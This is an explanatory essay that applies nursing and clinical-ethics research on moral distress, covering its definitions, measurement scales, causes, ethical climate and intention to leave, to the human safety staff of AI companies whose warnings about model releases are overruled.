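# Moral distress and attrition among safety staff at AI companies: what research on nurses and clinical ethics consultants shows

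## What moral distress is and how it is measured

AI companies employ safety staff to find, assess and reduce the dangers of their models, and to object when they think the company is ignoring one. These staff test models before release and report their findings to the people in charge. They may advise against a release but can seldom stop it, because the decision usually rests with executives who also have to consider revenue, competitors and launch dates. Someone in this job can spend weeks showing that a model needs more testing and then see it released on schedule. Some safety staff have resigned publicly.

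Healthcare researchers use the term "moral distress" for the strain people feel when they believe an action is right but a constraint, usually an institutional one, keeps them from taking it. Researchers have measured it in nurses for decades and have since looked for it in physicians, pharmacists, social workers and police officers.

Nurses are a plausible comparison for safety staff because they spend hours with a patient, often form a firm view of what the treatment is doing, and then carry out a plan that a physician, a family or an administrator chose. Clinical ethics consultants seem closer still, because they recommend a course of action in ethically disputed cases but usually cannot decide on it. Much of what they report is secondary moral distress, which comes from advising on or witnessing somebody else's constrained situation. The harm that a safety researcher fears may be months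 away, affect strangers, or never happen, whereas a nurse's patient is in the room. Research would have to show whether the comparison holds despite these differences, and the evidence from AI companies is much more limited than the evidence from hospitals.

### Jameton's definition

The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term "moral distress" in a 1984 book on nursing ethics. Jameton (2017), in *What Moral Distress in Nursing History Could Suggest about the Future*, recalls that the idea came from classroom discussions with nursing students, some of them senior clinicians. They regretted having had to perform painful procedures on patients they thought were beyond cure. A common example was suctioning the airways of people who had been on respirators for weeks and were not going to leave the hospital alive. Bioethics textbooks of the time treated ethics mainly as reasoning about hard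 cases. These students had already reached an answer, but their job required them to act against it.

The definition has three parts: a moral judgment, a constraint on acting according to it, and the psychological strain that results. Critics have questioned all three.

Jameton wrote that a person in moral distress "knows" the right thing to do. *What is Moral Distress*, a University of Essex discussion paper, points out that this would limit moral distress to people who have judged correctly. A nurse who was sincerely mistaken about a patient's interests would not qualify. Most later writers avoid this problem by referring to what a person believes is right. That is also the sensible reading for safety staff, since nobody may ever learn whether a given warning was correct.

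Constraints rarely make it strictly impossible to act, since a nurse can nearly always refuse an order and an employee can nearly always quit. Jameton's phrase was "nearly impossible", which allows for actions that are possible but would have serious consequences for the person who takes them. Epstein and Delgado, in *Understanding and Addressing Moral Distress* (2010), divide constraints into external ones, such as power imbalances, pressure to cut costs and a lack of support from administrators, and internal ones, such as self-doubt or fear of losing one's job. The two overlap in practice, because people who fear losing their jobs usually have reason to.

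Bennett (2025), in *Moral Distress, Disempowerment, and Responsibility*, gives what seems the best explanation of how moral distress differs from guilt, shame and plain stress, which is that the person lacked the power to do otherwise. A health worker who controls a patient's treatment, makes a mistake and feels terrible about it is feeling guilt. Bennett's example of moral distress is a nurse whose hospital orders expensive and unnecessary blood tests for every new patient. The nurse objects to the practice but has no authority to prevent it. The same description fits a safety researcher who objects to a product launch but has no authority to prevent it.

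### Should the definition include uncertainty?

Jameton distinguished sharply between moral distress and a moral dilemma, and two of Epstein and Delgado's cases illustrate the difference. In one, a man of 92 with advanced Alzheimer's disease can no longer swallow. His children want a feeding tube, but the staff think it would only distress him. Both options have serious ethical arguments behind them and serious costs, so this is a dilemma. In the other, a nursing-home resident with dementia kicks and punches the people who care for him, and three of them have needed emergency treatment. The nurses are confident that he needs some sedation, but his wife refuses it, and the doctors, who see him only briefly, do not grasp how bad things are. This is moral distress, because the nurses have decided what should be done and cannot get anyone to act on it.

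Others think this definition is too narrow. In *A Broader Understanding of Moral Distress* (2016), Campbell, Ulrich and Grady describe six kinds of distress that it excludes, including distress from uncertainty, dilemmas and moral bad luck. They propose that moral distress include any negative feeling about oneself that arises from one's perceived involvement in a morally undesirable situation. In *Moral Distress in Clinical Ethics*, Burgart and Kruse, two physicians who work as ethics consultants, support the broader definition from experience. Colleagues often come to them sure that something is wrong but unsure what would be right, with no institutional constraint preventing them from acting. The narrow definition does not cover this kind of distress.

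Fourie (2017) makes the best argument for the broad definition, in *Who Is Experiencing What Kind of Moral Distress*. Fourie argues that people care about moral distress because it tends to go with harm to patients, harm to staff, and an unfair distribution of burdens between professions. Distress from uncertainty can involve the same harms, so it is hard to see why only distress from constraint should count. Fourie would make "constraint-distress" and "uncertainty-distress" separate categories of moral distress.

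McCarthy and Monteverde (2018), in *The Standard Account of Moral Distress and Why We Should Keep It*, defend the narrow view. They distinguish a constrained person, who believes something is right but feels unable to act on that belief, from an uncertain person, who has no settled belief yet. An ethics discussion may help someone who is uncertain, but someone who is constrained has usually finished discussing and needs the obstacle removed. They also worry that a broad definition draws attention away from the obstacle, because if moral distress is any bad feeling about a moral situation, researchers can study it at length without asking who had the power to decide. Wocial (2016), in *A Misunderstanding of Moral Distress*, also objects that the definition from Campbell and colleagues is too broad.

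The two sides are closer than they sound. Fourie warns against adding every kind of distress into a single total because that would hide the special burden on people with little authority. McCarthy and Monteverde accept that one situation can produce both uncertainty and moral distress. They reproduce the account of a nurse who complained to "the powers that be" and to the physician, and saw nothing happen. The nurse is thinking of leaving the profession, and also asks, "What if I'm wrong?" They present this as a textbook case of the narrow kind of moral distress, but the nurse expresses doubt throughout, and being ignored may well have produced some of it.

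Bennett's work suggests a way to define moral distress that keeps the constraint but doesn't require certainty about what is right. In some of the cases Bennett collects, the institution prevents people from forming a judgment at all. In one, a physician had to proceed with an organ donation from a brain-dead pregnant woman without knowing how colleagues had reached the decision. The physician asked for an ethics consultation and was refused. In another, a student nurse heard a severely disabled patient say they did not want to live. A physician sent the student for 30 milligrams of morphine, then to another patient, and the student came back to find the first patient dead. Nobody ever discussed it with the student, who decades later still objected to having been sent out of the room, though not to the death itself.

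This matters for safety staff, who rarely know that a model is dangerous. Usually they have an estimate of how likely it is, and colleagues whose estimates differ. But they may be quite certain that a test that needed four weeks was given only four days, or that the people making the decision never read the results. Being certain of such a flaw in the process is enough to meet even the narrow definition, and the constraint is as clear as any in a hospital.

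### Burnout, moral injury and moral stress

Burnout is exhaustion, cynicism and a sense of ineffectiveness caused by work. It doesn't need a moral cause, and a nurse can burn out from night shifts alone. In a 2019 commentary for the National Academy of Medicine, Connie Ulrich and Christine Grady list burnout, depression and fatigue among the possible effects of moral distress. Lang-Illievich, Danninger and colleagues (2026), in *Interventions to Address Moral Distress in Nurses and Other Healthcare Professionals*, cite evidence of an independent association between moral distress and severe burnout among critical care staff. The two still call for different responses, because time off may help an exhausted person recover but doesn't address the decision that overrode a distressed person's advice.

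Moral distress is harder to distinguish from other distress in a real workplace than the definitions suggest. Oelhafen, Monteverde and Trachsel (2024), in *Overestimating prevalence*, compare two encounters with a supervisor. In one, the supervisor belittles a health worker, which hurts but raises no question about how to treat anybody else. In the other, the supervisor forbids the worker to treat a patient in the way the worker believes is right. Only the second is a moral event in their sense. But a single conversation can easily include both, and a worker who leaves it angry may not know which part upset them.

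Moral injury, a term with military origins, is more severe than moral distress. It is lasting psychological harm after a person does, fails to prevent or witnesses something that violates deeply held moral beliefs. The person need not have been constrained, so a soldier may suffer it after freely deciding to fire a shot. Researchers have usually tied moral injury to rare and extreme events and moral distress to the everyday difficulties of a job. *A Scoping Review of Moral Stressors, Moral Distress and Moral Injury*, on healthcare workers in the COVID-19 pandemic, argues that this distinction did not hold during the pandemic, when everyday moral strains were so continuous that their cumulative effect resembled repeated trauma.

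Moral stress, at the mild end, is the tension that comes with noticing a moral demand at work. The nursing researcher Kim Lützén and colleagues regard it as a condition of ethical practice that can energise people who manage to act on it. On this view, an ethics consultant or a safety researcher who never felt any would be bad at the job. A manager who tried to eliminate it would therefore be making a mistake, and might end up hiring people who do not notice problems.

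### Moral residue and the crescendo effect

Moral distress can outlast the episode that caused it. By 1993 Jameton had separated "initial" distress, the frustration and anxiety of meeting an obstacle, from "reactive" distress, which people feel when they have not acted on their initial distress. Later writers called what remains after the episode "moral residue". George Webster and Françoise Baylis, who described it in 2000, tied it to occasions when we have "seriously compromised ourselves or allowed ourselves to be compromised".

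In 2009 Elizabeth Epstein and Ann Hamric combined the two ideas in a model called the crescendo effect, which the case of the violent nursing-home resident illustrates. Within days of his arrival, the nurses judge that he needs sedation. Their distress rises over the following weeks as the administrators do nothing and a doctor remarks that he gives no trouble during examinations. When he has a stroke and goes to hospital, their distress drops sharply, but not to zero, because they remember that they said what was wrong and nobody listened. The distress that remains is the residue, and their distress in the next episode starts from that level.

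Suppose, using invented numbers, that each bad case adds 6 points to a nurse's distress and that 1 point remains afterward. In the first case, distress rises from 0 to 6 and then falls to 1. In the second, it peaks at 7 and settles at 2. By the fifth, the peak is 10 and the resting level is 5, although none of the cases was worse than the first. Distress therefore builds in two crescendos, one within each case and a slower one in the baseline. Epstein and Delgado add that the same problems tend to recur on a given ward, so each new case also revives the memory of earlier ones. They write that in intensive care, the distress has less to do with the individual patient than with the dread of "here we go again".

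Epstein and Hamric describe three ways this can end. People may go numb and stop noticing moral problems. They may object more forcefully, either in useful ways, such as calling in an ethics consultant, or in less useful ones, such as recording their dissent in a patient's chart. Or they may burn out and perhaps leave. If the model is right, the incident that drives someone out may not be the worst one they experienced, and an employer who looks only at that incident will misunderstand why they resigned.

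Epstein and Hamric, in *Moral Distress, Moral Residue, and the Crescendo Effect*, based the crescendo model on interviews with nurses and physicians, and Epstein and Delgado called it preliminary a year later. A proper test would follow the same people through several episodes and check whether the low points in their distress between episodes rise. It would also need a separate measure of residue, which none of the usual questionnaires provides. Most of the support has been indirect. The most popular evidence is weak, and it relies on the prediction that people with longer careers should report more distress if residue builds up. Epstein and Delgado knew of two studies that found this pattern, one of them unpublished, and another that did not. *Moral Distress Scores of Nurses Working in Intensive Care Units for Adults*, a systematic review, reports similarly mixed results across more studies.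 Some found more distress among experienced nurses, others found the most among newcomers, and at least one found no difference.

Even a consistent result would be hard to interpret, because years of service are a poor measure of accumulated residue. Nurses who gain seniority may also gain authority, which loosens the constraint. Some learn to cope. *Moral distress in healthcare professionals working with motor neuron disease*, a 2026 survey, notes that repeated exposure can sometimes improve people's ethical reasoning and their ability to function under strain. The people with the most residue may also have already left. *Dealing with difficult choices*, a study of disaster healthcare responders, acknowledges this problem. Its participants said that hard missions had helped them grow, but all of them were still working as responders, and the study had no access to anyone who had given up.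 *Adverse Moral Selection*, a 2026 paper on moral injury, adds that research on residue has focused on its effects on individuals and neglected how it changes a workforce. If the most troubled people leave first, a department's average distress could fall without any improvement in the department.

The crescendo effect is a believable account of what some clinicians describe, but nobody has yet shown how common it is or how fast the baseline rises.

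### The questionnaires

The nursing researcher Mary Corley and colleagues published the first widely used instrument, the Moral Distress Scale, in 2001. It listed distressing situations from critical care nursing, such as carrying out a physician's orders for unnecessary tests on a terminally ill patient, and nurses rated how often they encountered each one and how much it disturbed them. In 2012, Hamric and colleagues created the Moral Distress Scale–Revised, which cut the list to 21 items, covered more root causes of moral distress, and had versions for nurses, physicians and other professions. Epstein and colleagues revised it again in 2019, adding items on problems such as excessive documentation, and most recent research uses this version.

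The *Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals (MMD-HP)* lists 27 situations. Respondents rate each one for frequency, from 0 (never) to 4 (very frequently), and for distress, from 0 (none) to 4 (very distressed). If they have never met a situation, they rate how distressed they would be if they did. According to *Adaptation and validation of the Brazilian version of the Measure* (Beltrão, Beltrão and colleagues, 2023), the score for each situation is its frequency multiplied by its distress, from 0 to 16, and the total is the sum of the 27 scores, from 0 to 432.

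| Situation (shortened) | Frequency | Distress | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing aggressive treatment of a dying patient because nobody will decide to withdraw it | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Caring for more patients than is safe | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| No administrative action on a problem that is compromising care | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Documentation that gets in the way of care | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Fear of retribution for speaking up | 1 | 4 | 4 |
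| Pressure not to act on a colleague's unreported error | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| The other 21 items together | | | 56 |
| **Total** | | | **96** |

Because frequency is multiplied by distress, an event that has never happened to the respondent, such as the unreported error, adds nothing to the score, however awful it would be. Multiplying also pushes scores towards the bottom of the range. Someone who chose the middle option, 2, for every frequency and every level of distress would score 4 points an item and 108 in all, a quarter of the maximum. Beltrão and colleagues surveyed 322 Brazilian palliative care workers, who averaged about 104. That is roughly the score for choosing the middle option throughout, though it looks low against a maximum of 432.

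Lucia Wocial and Michael Weaver designed the far shorter Moral Distress Thermometer, a single question on which respondents rate the moral distress they have felt in connection with their work over the past two weeks, from 0 (none) to 10 (worst possible). According to *Stress, resilience, and moral distress among health care providers in oncology*, its scores correlate moderately with those of a 2009 version of the longer scale. In *Levels of Moral Distress among Health Care Professionals*, 397 people working in hospitals and in the community averaged 4.4, and 45 percent rated their distress "uncomfortable" or higher. The Thermometer does not identify causes, but because it contains no list of clinical situations, researchers can use it in new settings with little rewriting. *State Abortion Policy and Moral Distress Among Clinicians Providing Abortion* used a modified version for clinicians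 constrained by a change in the law.

### What a score leaves open

No agreed threshold separates a harmful score from a tolerable one. Beltrão and colleagues say only that a higher total means more moral distress. In their sample, people who had left a job over moral distress, or had considered it, scored higher on average, but the ranges overlapped almost completely. At least one person who had left scored 0, and at least one who had never considered leaving scored 296. A total can help to compare groups, or the same group before and after a change, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a particular person's distress is harmful.

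A single total also hides whether the distress was frequent or severe. The nurse in the example got 4 points for constant, mildly annoying paperwork and 4 for a rare but severe fear of retaliation. Oelhafen and colleagues object to multiplying frequency by intensity for this reason. Frequency may depend mostly on the ward and its workload, and intensity partly on how a person copes. The combined score doesn't show which one drives an outcome such as burnout, so these researchers would record the events and the distress separately.

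Their larger complaint is that many items mix moral and non-moral causes. Having to care for too many patients troubles a nurse's conscience, but it is also exhausting. One MMD-HP item, about feeling unsafe or bullied among colleagues, involves no moral judgment about a patient's care. Beltrão and colleagues report very high internal consistency for the questionnaire (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94, where 1 is the maximum), meaning that people who score high on some items tend to score high on the rest. This could be because the items all measure moral distress, or because they all reflect a badly run hospital. Oelhafen and colleagues conclude that published figures probably overstate how common moral distress is, by an unknown amount, though they add that those who do have it may suffer considerably.

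Memory can also distort MMD-HP scores. The scale sets no time period, so respondents have to summarize months or years of work as a number between "never" and "very frequently". Someone who has already decided to quit may well recall more bad days than a colleague on the same ward who has decided to stay. The Thermometer's two-week window reduces this problem, but a survey sent out in the autumn would miss anything that happened in the spring.

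The long questionnaires were written for clinical work. Of the 27 items in the MMD-HP, 24 refer to patients, treatment or some other feature of medical work. An AI company could put the other three to its safety staff unchanged. They concern seeing a breach of a code of ethics without enough support to report it, fear of retribution for speaking up, and feeling unsafe or bullied among colleagues. A version for AI developers would need replacements for the 24 medical items, and until someone writes them, a hospital's score of 104 has no equivalent at an AI company.

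## Surveys of nurses on the causes of moral distress

Researchers usually sort the causes of moral distress into three levels. Patient-level causes arise in treating a particular person, such as when a nurse thinks intensive treatment is only prolonging death. Team-level causes involve how colleagues work together, such as poor communication and incompetence. System-level causes come from the organization, such as too few staff, pressure to cut costs, and administrators who ignore a problem. Survey results differ on which level matters most, partly because the surveys cover different kinds of wards.

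### Which situations score highest

Mai, Seidlein and colleagues (2026), in *Moral distress and moral injury among nurses in German acute inpatient care*, surveyed 1,323 hospital nurses in the spring of 2023. The nurses rated twelve situations for how much distress each one caused, from 0 (none) to 4 (very high), and for how often it happened, from 0 (never) to 4 (several times a week). Mai and colleagues did not group the situations by level, but these eight are fairly easy to place:

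| Situation (shortened) | Level | Distress | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate staffing | System | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Administrative or budgetary pressure that prevents ethical care | System | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Colleagues who lack competence | Team | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Care that suffers from a lack of continuity in the team | Team | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| False hope given to patients or families | Patient | 2.6 | 2.0 |
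| Suffering that continues because of a physician's inadequate orders | Patient | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Carrying out orders for inappropriate tests or treatments | Patient | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Uncollegial collaboration that lowers the standard of care | Team | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The two system-level causes rank highest on both measures. More than half of the nurses gave understaffing the highest possible distress rating, and 39 percent encountered it several times a week. Taking no action over a colleague's unreported medical error had the lowest distress score of the twelve, 1.6, but 48 percent of the nurses had never been in that position.

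In intensive care, treatment that nurses consider futile, or unlikely to help the patient recover, often ranks above other causes of moral distress. *Exploring the Relation Between Nursing Workload and Moral Distress, Burnout, and Turnover* (2025) covers 155 Latvian intensive care nurses who completed the MMD-HP questionnaire. The situation they met most often was continuing aggressive treatment of someone who would very probably die (2.35 out of 4), followed by excessive documentation (2.26) and having more patients than they could safely care for (2.18). In *Factors contributing to moral distress among intensive care nurses*, Ahmad, Bani-Issa and Refaat (2024) describe a Thai study in which almost 80 percent of the distressing situations that nurses mentioned concerned the end of life. In *Ethical decision-making climate, moral distress, and intention to leave among ICU professionals*,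 Silverman and colleagues (2022) report that intensive care nurses' moral distress averaged 7.6 out of 16 for inappropriate treatment decisions, compared with 4.7 for organizational restrictions and 4.5 for poor teamwork.

But this isn't true of every intensive care unit. *Linguistic and psychometric validation of a German version* (2026) tested the translated MMD-HP at two German sites. Care compromised by a lack of resources, equipment or beds had the highest average score (7.9 out of 16), followed by poor team communication (7.1). Unsafe patient numbers averaged 6.3, and aggressive treatment of a dying patient only 3.5. The importance of futile treatment therefore seems to vary with the hospital or country as well as the type of ward.

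Studies of emergency departments give even less consistent results. *When Ethics Hurts*, a scoping review (a survey of the existing research on a subject) by Walters, Murray and Young (2026), includes two studies, each from a single Iranian hospital. In one, the most severe distress came from starting life-saving treatment that nurses saw as futile. In the other, distress was highest when nurses worked in unsafe or understaffed conditions. The studies used different questionnaires, which may explain some of the disagreement. A larger study in 18 Turkish hospitals found that distress came from a mixture of incompetent colleagues, unsafe staffing, cost pressures and poor communication.

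Small differences in rank mean little. In *Inductive process of moral distress development in viewpoints from surgical nurses* (2024), 180 Iranian nurses gave unnecessary physician's orders an average intensity of 2.65, incompetent colleagues 2.63 and unsafe colleagues 2.62, scores so close that another group of nurses could easily have reversed the order.

The type of work also affects which causes of distress staff can report. *Moral distress among acute mental health nurses* (Lamoureux, Mitchell and Forster, 2024) describes a Japanese survey in which going along with violations of patients' rights was more distressing than low staffing (2.64 against 1.69 on a seven-point scale). System-level causes scored highest among the dietitians in *Moral Distress and Intention to Leave Current Position Among Registered Dietitians* (2026), who are not at the bedside all day. An unsafe number of patients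 was the most distressing situation for the 307 Korean nurses in *Moral Distress, Burnout, Turnover Intention, and Coping Strategies among Korean Nurses* (2024), who had cared for COVID-19 patients.

System-level causes seem to matter most across hospital work as a whole, and patient-level causes in many intensive care units, but the two overlap. Ahmad and colleagues describe nurses who had to continue aggressive treatment after the team had decided to switch to comfort care, because the physicians preferred to wait until the weekend was over. A nurse filling in a questionnaire would probably report this as futile treatment, a patient-level cause, even though it happened because the physicians had the authority to delay the switch for their own convenience. To prevent this, a hospital would need to change who can act on such decisions at weekends. Training nurses to cope with dying patients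 would not remove the delay.

### Powerlessness and not being heard

Ahmad and colleagues drew four themes from 17 studies of intensive care nurses: powerlessness, end-of-life care, ineffective teamwork and personal characteristics. Powerlessness came up in nearly all of the studies. Nurses described physicians who disregarded their opinions, families who directed treatment, and managers who put the hospital's finances first.

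*Registered Nurses' Moral Distress and Coping Strategies in Adult Tertiary Care* (Alfaifi, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 studies from specialized adult hospital settings and reached a similar conclusion. The studies repeatedly reported limited authority over decisions, along with inadequate staffing and weak support from leaders. In one study, 23 Dutch nurses were distressed both by life-prolonging treatment and by having no part in the decision to give it. In another, 21 British nurses described what the researchers call epistemic injustice, meaning that others did not treat them as credible sources of knowledge. This complaint differs from losing an argument, because a nurse may accept being overruled by someone who has listened.

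Both reviews include the same 21 British nurses and 14 South Korean nurses, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. In addition, most of the studies in Alfaifi and colleagues' review are small interview studies, which are good for describing how powerlessness feels but not for measuring how much distress it causes.

Mai and colleagues asked nurses whether they were satisfied with how far their team considered their point of view. Satisfied nurses scored only 0.17 points lower on a distress scale that ran from about −3 to 3.4, after the researchers allowed for staffing, organizational support and several other factors. The nurses' general sense that the hospital valued them and cared about their well-being mattered more. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of this support went with 0.16 points less distress, so the model predicts a gap of almost a full point between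 a nurse at the bottom of the scale and one at the top. All the factors together explained only a modest part of the differences in distress between nurses (a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 0 would mean that they explained nothing).

If powerlessness causes moral distress, nurses with more autonomy should have less of it, but the survey evidence is mixed. In one survey of 277 critical care nurses that Ahmad and colleagues reviewed, those who felt more empowered experienced distress less often. But *Intensive Care Unit Nurses' Professional Autonomy*, a 2024 review, includes a survey of 180 Iranian nurses in which those with more professional autonomy reported more distress, with a correlation of 0.33. This may be because nurses who are used to exercising their own judgment form more opinions about treatment and mind more when somebody overrules them. If so, freedom to reach a conclusion could increase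 distress when it comes without any power over the decision, as it does for safety staff who may investigate whatever they like but have no say over a release. This explanation is a guess based on one survey, and the result could also be peculiar to the hospitals or the autonomy questionnaire.

### Ethical climate

Most quantitative research on being heard uses the broader concept of ethical climate, the extent to which staff perceive that they can raise ethical concerns and that those concerns will affect decisions. A 2025 meta-analysis in *Nursing Ethics* combined 31 studies of 7,635 nurses in 14 countries. Twelve of the studies came from the United States, and 19 included intensive care nurses. Across the 25 studies (6,696 nurses) that reported the correlation between ethical climate and overall moral distress, the pooled correlation was −0.49 (95 percent confidence interval −0.59 to −0.38).

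A correlation measures how closely two scores move together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (they always rise together). To pool correlations, researchers transform each study's result so that its margin of error is easier to calculate, average the results with more weight on the more precise studies, and convert the average back. If we split nurses into halves by how well they rated their ethical climate, and again by how distressed they were, a correlation of −0.49 would put about 66 percent of those with better climate ratings in the less distressed half, assuming both scores followed a bell curve. With no relationship, it would be 50 percent. Squaring the correlation gives 0.24, so climate ratings statistically account for about a quarter of the variation in distress.

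The results of the 25 studies behind this average differ a lot (statisticians call this heterogeneity). If the studies had all been measuring the same underlying correlation, a sample this large would have produced an interval of roughly −0.51 to −0.47, but the actual interval is more than five times as wide. A rough calculation from that width suggests that the true correlation in a new group of nurses could be anywhere from about −0.8 to slightly above zero.

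Some of this disagreement is related to differences among the nurses studied. The correlation was stronger in studies whose participants averaged at least ten years of experience (−0.53) or at least 30 years of age (−0.50), and in those where women made up at least half the sample (−0.48). One of the two analyses that compared intensive care with oncology found a weaker correlation in intensive care. The average correlation also ranged from −0.40 to −0.56 depending on the climate questionnaire used. Neither the country nor the moral distress questionnaire made a difference.

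The most important difference between the studies is how they recruited nurses. The average correlation was −0.48 in studies that used convenience samples, made up of nurses who were easy to reach, and −0.28 in those that selected nurses at random. Using the lower figure would reduce the shared variation from about a quarter to 8 percent. An invitation to a survey about moral distress may attract both nurses with a grievance and nurses who are proud of their ward, which would exaggerate the relationship. Only three studies used random sampling, so the lower figure is uncertain, but it is close to the −0.30 that *Factors of Hospital Ethical Climate among Hospital Nurses in Korea* (Noh and Kim, 2024) found by pooling Korean studies. However, *Enhancing Understanding of Moral Distress* (Epstein, Whitehead and colleagues, 2019) reported a stronger correlation of −0.55 in the first test of the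 MMD-HP. A relationship almost certainly exists, but −0.49 probably overstates its strength.

### Do traits or conditions explain more?

Findings on age, sex and education give little support to the idea that moral distress depends mainly on the individual nurse. In the studies Ahmad and colleagues reviewed, two found more distress in younger nurses and two found more in older nurses. One study found more distress in women, another found more in men, and a third found no difference. Results for length of experience are equally mixed. In acute mental health care, Lamoureux and colleagues report only weak correlations between distress and demographic characteristics.

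Moral sensitivity, the ability to notice that a situation raises a moral question, is a more plausible candidate, but researchers disagree about whether it raises or lowers distress. *The level of moral sensitivity among nurses* (2025), a meta-analysis, treats it as protective, because people need to recognize a moral problem before they can deal with it. *The relationship between moral distress and clinical care quality among nurses* (2024) cites research by Ohnishi in which more sensitive nurses were more distressed, presumably because they notice more that is wrong. Both effects could be real, and which is larger might depend on whether anything is done about the problems nurses notice. Noh and Kim found a correlation of 0.48 between ethical sensitivity and ethical climate, so in a study that did not account for climate, sensitivity could appear to reduce distress when the reduction actually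 came from a better climate.

Moral resilience is the capacity to keep one's integrity and continue to function under moral strain. In *The effect of moral distress on emergency nurses' burnout* (2026), its correlation with moral distress was only −0.24, and even this may be inflated by how resilience is measured. One of the four parts of the standard resilience scale covers helplessness and persistent distress and is reverse-scored, according to *Validity and Reliability of the Korean Version* (2026). An item quoted in *Self-compassion and work engagement among clinical nurses* covers often feeling powerless when facing ethical dilemmas. A nurse who agrees with it gets a lower resilience score for describing something very close to moral distress. An American study of 173 emergency nurses, also included by Walters and colleagues, used a general resilience scale and found no direct correlation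 with moral distress.

Resilience may not be a very fixed trait either. In a meta-analysis of 24 studies and 9,510 nurses, Yang and colleagues found that average moral resilience differed by clinical department and type of employment. More resilient people may choose certain departments, but it is at least as likely that some jobs reduce resilience.

Whether conditions explain much more of the variation in distress than traits do depends on which figure for ethical climate is used. The headline figure is about 24 percent, compared with 6 percent for moral resilience, but the random-sample figure is 8 percent, hardly more than for resilience. These percentages also come from different groups of nurses, and a fair comparison would measure climate and resilience in the same people.

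Individual differences are large. The intensive care nurses in the German test of the MMD-HP worked at only two sites, yet their totals ranged from 3 to 325 out of 432. Their assignments and supervisors may have differed, but working conditions probably don't explain the whole gap. *Estimation of moral distress among nurses* (2023) pooled 86 papers and attributed 98.4 percent of the variation in their average scores to differences between studies rather than chance. Those differences could come from workplaces, but also from the questionnaires used and how people in different countries tend to answer them.

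Working conditions probably contribute more to moral distress than nurses' individual resilience does, though how much more is uncertain. The evidence comes more from what nurses report than from comparing correlations. They complain most about staffing, resources and treatment decisions, and making nurses more resilient would not reduce their patient loads.

### When the same person reports cause and effect

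Nearly all of these studies are cross-sectional, meaning they surveyed people once. All the quantitative data in the *Nursing Ethics* meta-analysis are cross-sectional, and Walters and colleagues found no study that followed emergency nurses over time. Such surveys can identify common complaints and show that distressed nurses tend to describe worse workplaces, but they cannot show how much distress would fall if a hospital hired more nurses or its managers started to listen.

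The influence may run the other way, since a nurse who is distressed about a patient may come to see the whole hospital as unethical. Of the 12 studies in the meta-analysis that took a position on direction, ten treated climate as a cause of distress, and two proposed that distress shapes how nurses perceive the climate. A single survey cannot show which explanation is correct.

Another is that the same person provides both ratings. Someone who is generally discontented may answer every question harshly, which creates a correlation even between things that have no effect on each other. If general discontent correlated at 0.5 with distress and at −0.5 with ratings of climate, it would by itself produce a correlation of −0.25 (the product of the two), almost the whole correlation found in random samples. To produce the full −0.49, those correlations would have to be about 0.7 and −0.7, which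 seems too strong for discontent to be the only explanation. Mai and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own survey. It also makes the correlation of 0.70 between workload and moral distress in the German test of the MMD-HP hard to interpret, because the nurses rated their own workload.

The questionnaires overlap as well. The MMD-HP includes items about administrators who fail to act on a problem and about seeing a breach of ethics without enough support to report it. Both items describe a poor ethical climate, so some of the correlation between the two measures comes from measuring the same things.

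Some evidence suggests that discontent does not fully explain the link between climate and moral distress. Ten studies in the meta-analysis reported separate results for how often moral distress occurred or how intense it was. Climate had a correlation of −0.37 with frequency but only −0.15 with intensity. (The meta-analysis reports the second result as statistically insignificant, although its confidence interval, −0.21 to −0.10, excludes zero.) If discontented nurses simply gave the worst answer to every question, their intensity ratings should correlate with climate about as strongly as their frequency ratings do. The results fit better with the idea that a good climate prevents some distressing situations but does less to soften the ones that still happen.

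A few researchers have measured working conditions and moral distress at different times. Plouffe, Nazarov and colleagues (2023), in *The mediating roles of workplace support and ethical work environment*, surveyed 239 Canadian health workers, 42 percent of them nurses, three times during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants rated their leaders first, their ethical environment and workplace support three months later, and their moral distress three months after that. Ratings of the ethical environment had a correlation of −0.61 with later distress, stronger than the average in the one-time surveys. In their statistical model, the ethical environment accounted for about 65 percent of the relationship between senior leadership and distress, which suggests that leaders affect distress largely through the workplace they create.

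The three-month gap makes it less likely that a bad day affected both answers, but lasting discontent still could have. The researchers did not adjust for how distressed people were at the start, so earlier distress could have lowered the ratings of the workplace and also persisted to the end. Of the 1,926 people who completed the first survey, Plouffe and colleagues kept only those who completed three in a row and stayed in the same position with the same hours. The results therefore exclude anyone whose distress led them to quit during those six months.

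## Surveys linking moral distress to leaving a job

Health workers who report more moral distress are more likely to say they want to leave their jobs. Surveys in the United States, Sweden, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and China have all found this. Nearly all measured turnover intention (a stated plan or wish to leave), and very few recorded attrition (actual departures). The surveys therefore don't show how many resignations moral distress causes.

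### How strong the link is

In *Ethical decision-making climate, moral distress, and intention to leave among ICU professionals*, Silverman and colleagues surveyed 151 nurses and 55 physicians at a Baltimore hospital in the summer of 2021. Participants completed the MMD-HP and a questionnaire about the ethical climate for decisions, and rated their agreement with the statement "I have thoughts about leaving my current position/job." Intention to leave had a correlation of 0.52 with moral distress and −0.50 with ethical climate. The correlation between moral distress and ethical climate was −0.58.

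Distressed staff tend to report a poor climate, so the 0.52 might only reflect the climate. A partial correlation helps to check this, because it estimates how closely two scores move together among people who have the same score on a third measure. Silverman and colleagues used only simple correlations, but their three figures are enough to work out the partial ones. For distress and intention to leave, with climate held fixed, the calculation is:

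(0.52 − 0.58 × 0.50) ÷ √((1 − 0.58²) × (1 − 0.50²)) = 0.23 ÷ 0.705 ≈ 0.33

The same formula gives about −0.29 for climate and intention to leave with distress held fixed. Both relationships remain, though each is roughly 40 percent weaker. This suggests that distress is linked to wanting to leave even apart from climate, and that a bad climate also makes people want to leave for reasons other than distress. For example, they may dislike working where nobody listens. These partial figures are rough. No questionnaire captures climate perfectly, so the 0.33 for distress probably still includes some of climate's influence. The sample also combined two professions, and the nurses reported more distress, rated the climate lower and had a stronger wish to leave than the physicians. That difference alone would produce some correlation among all three measures.

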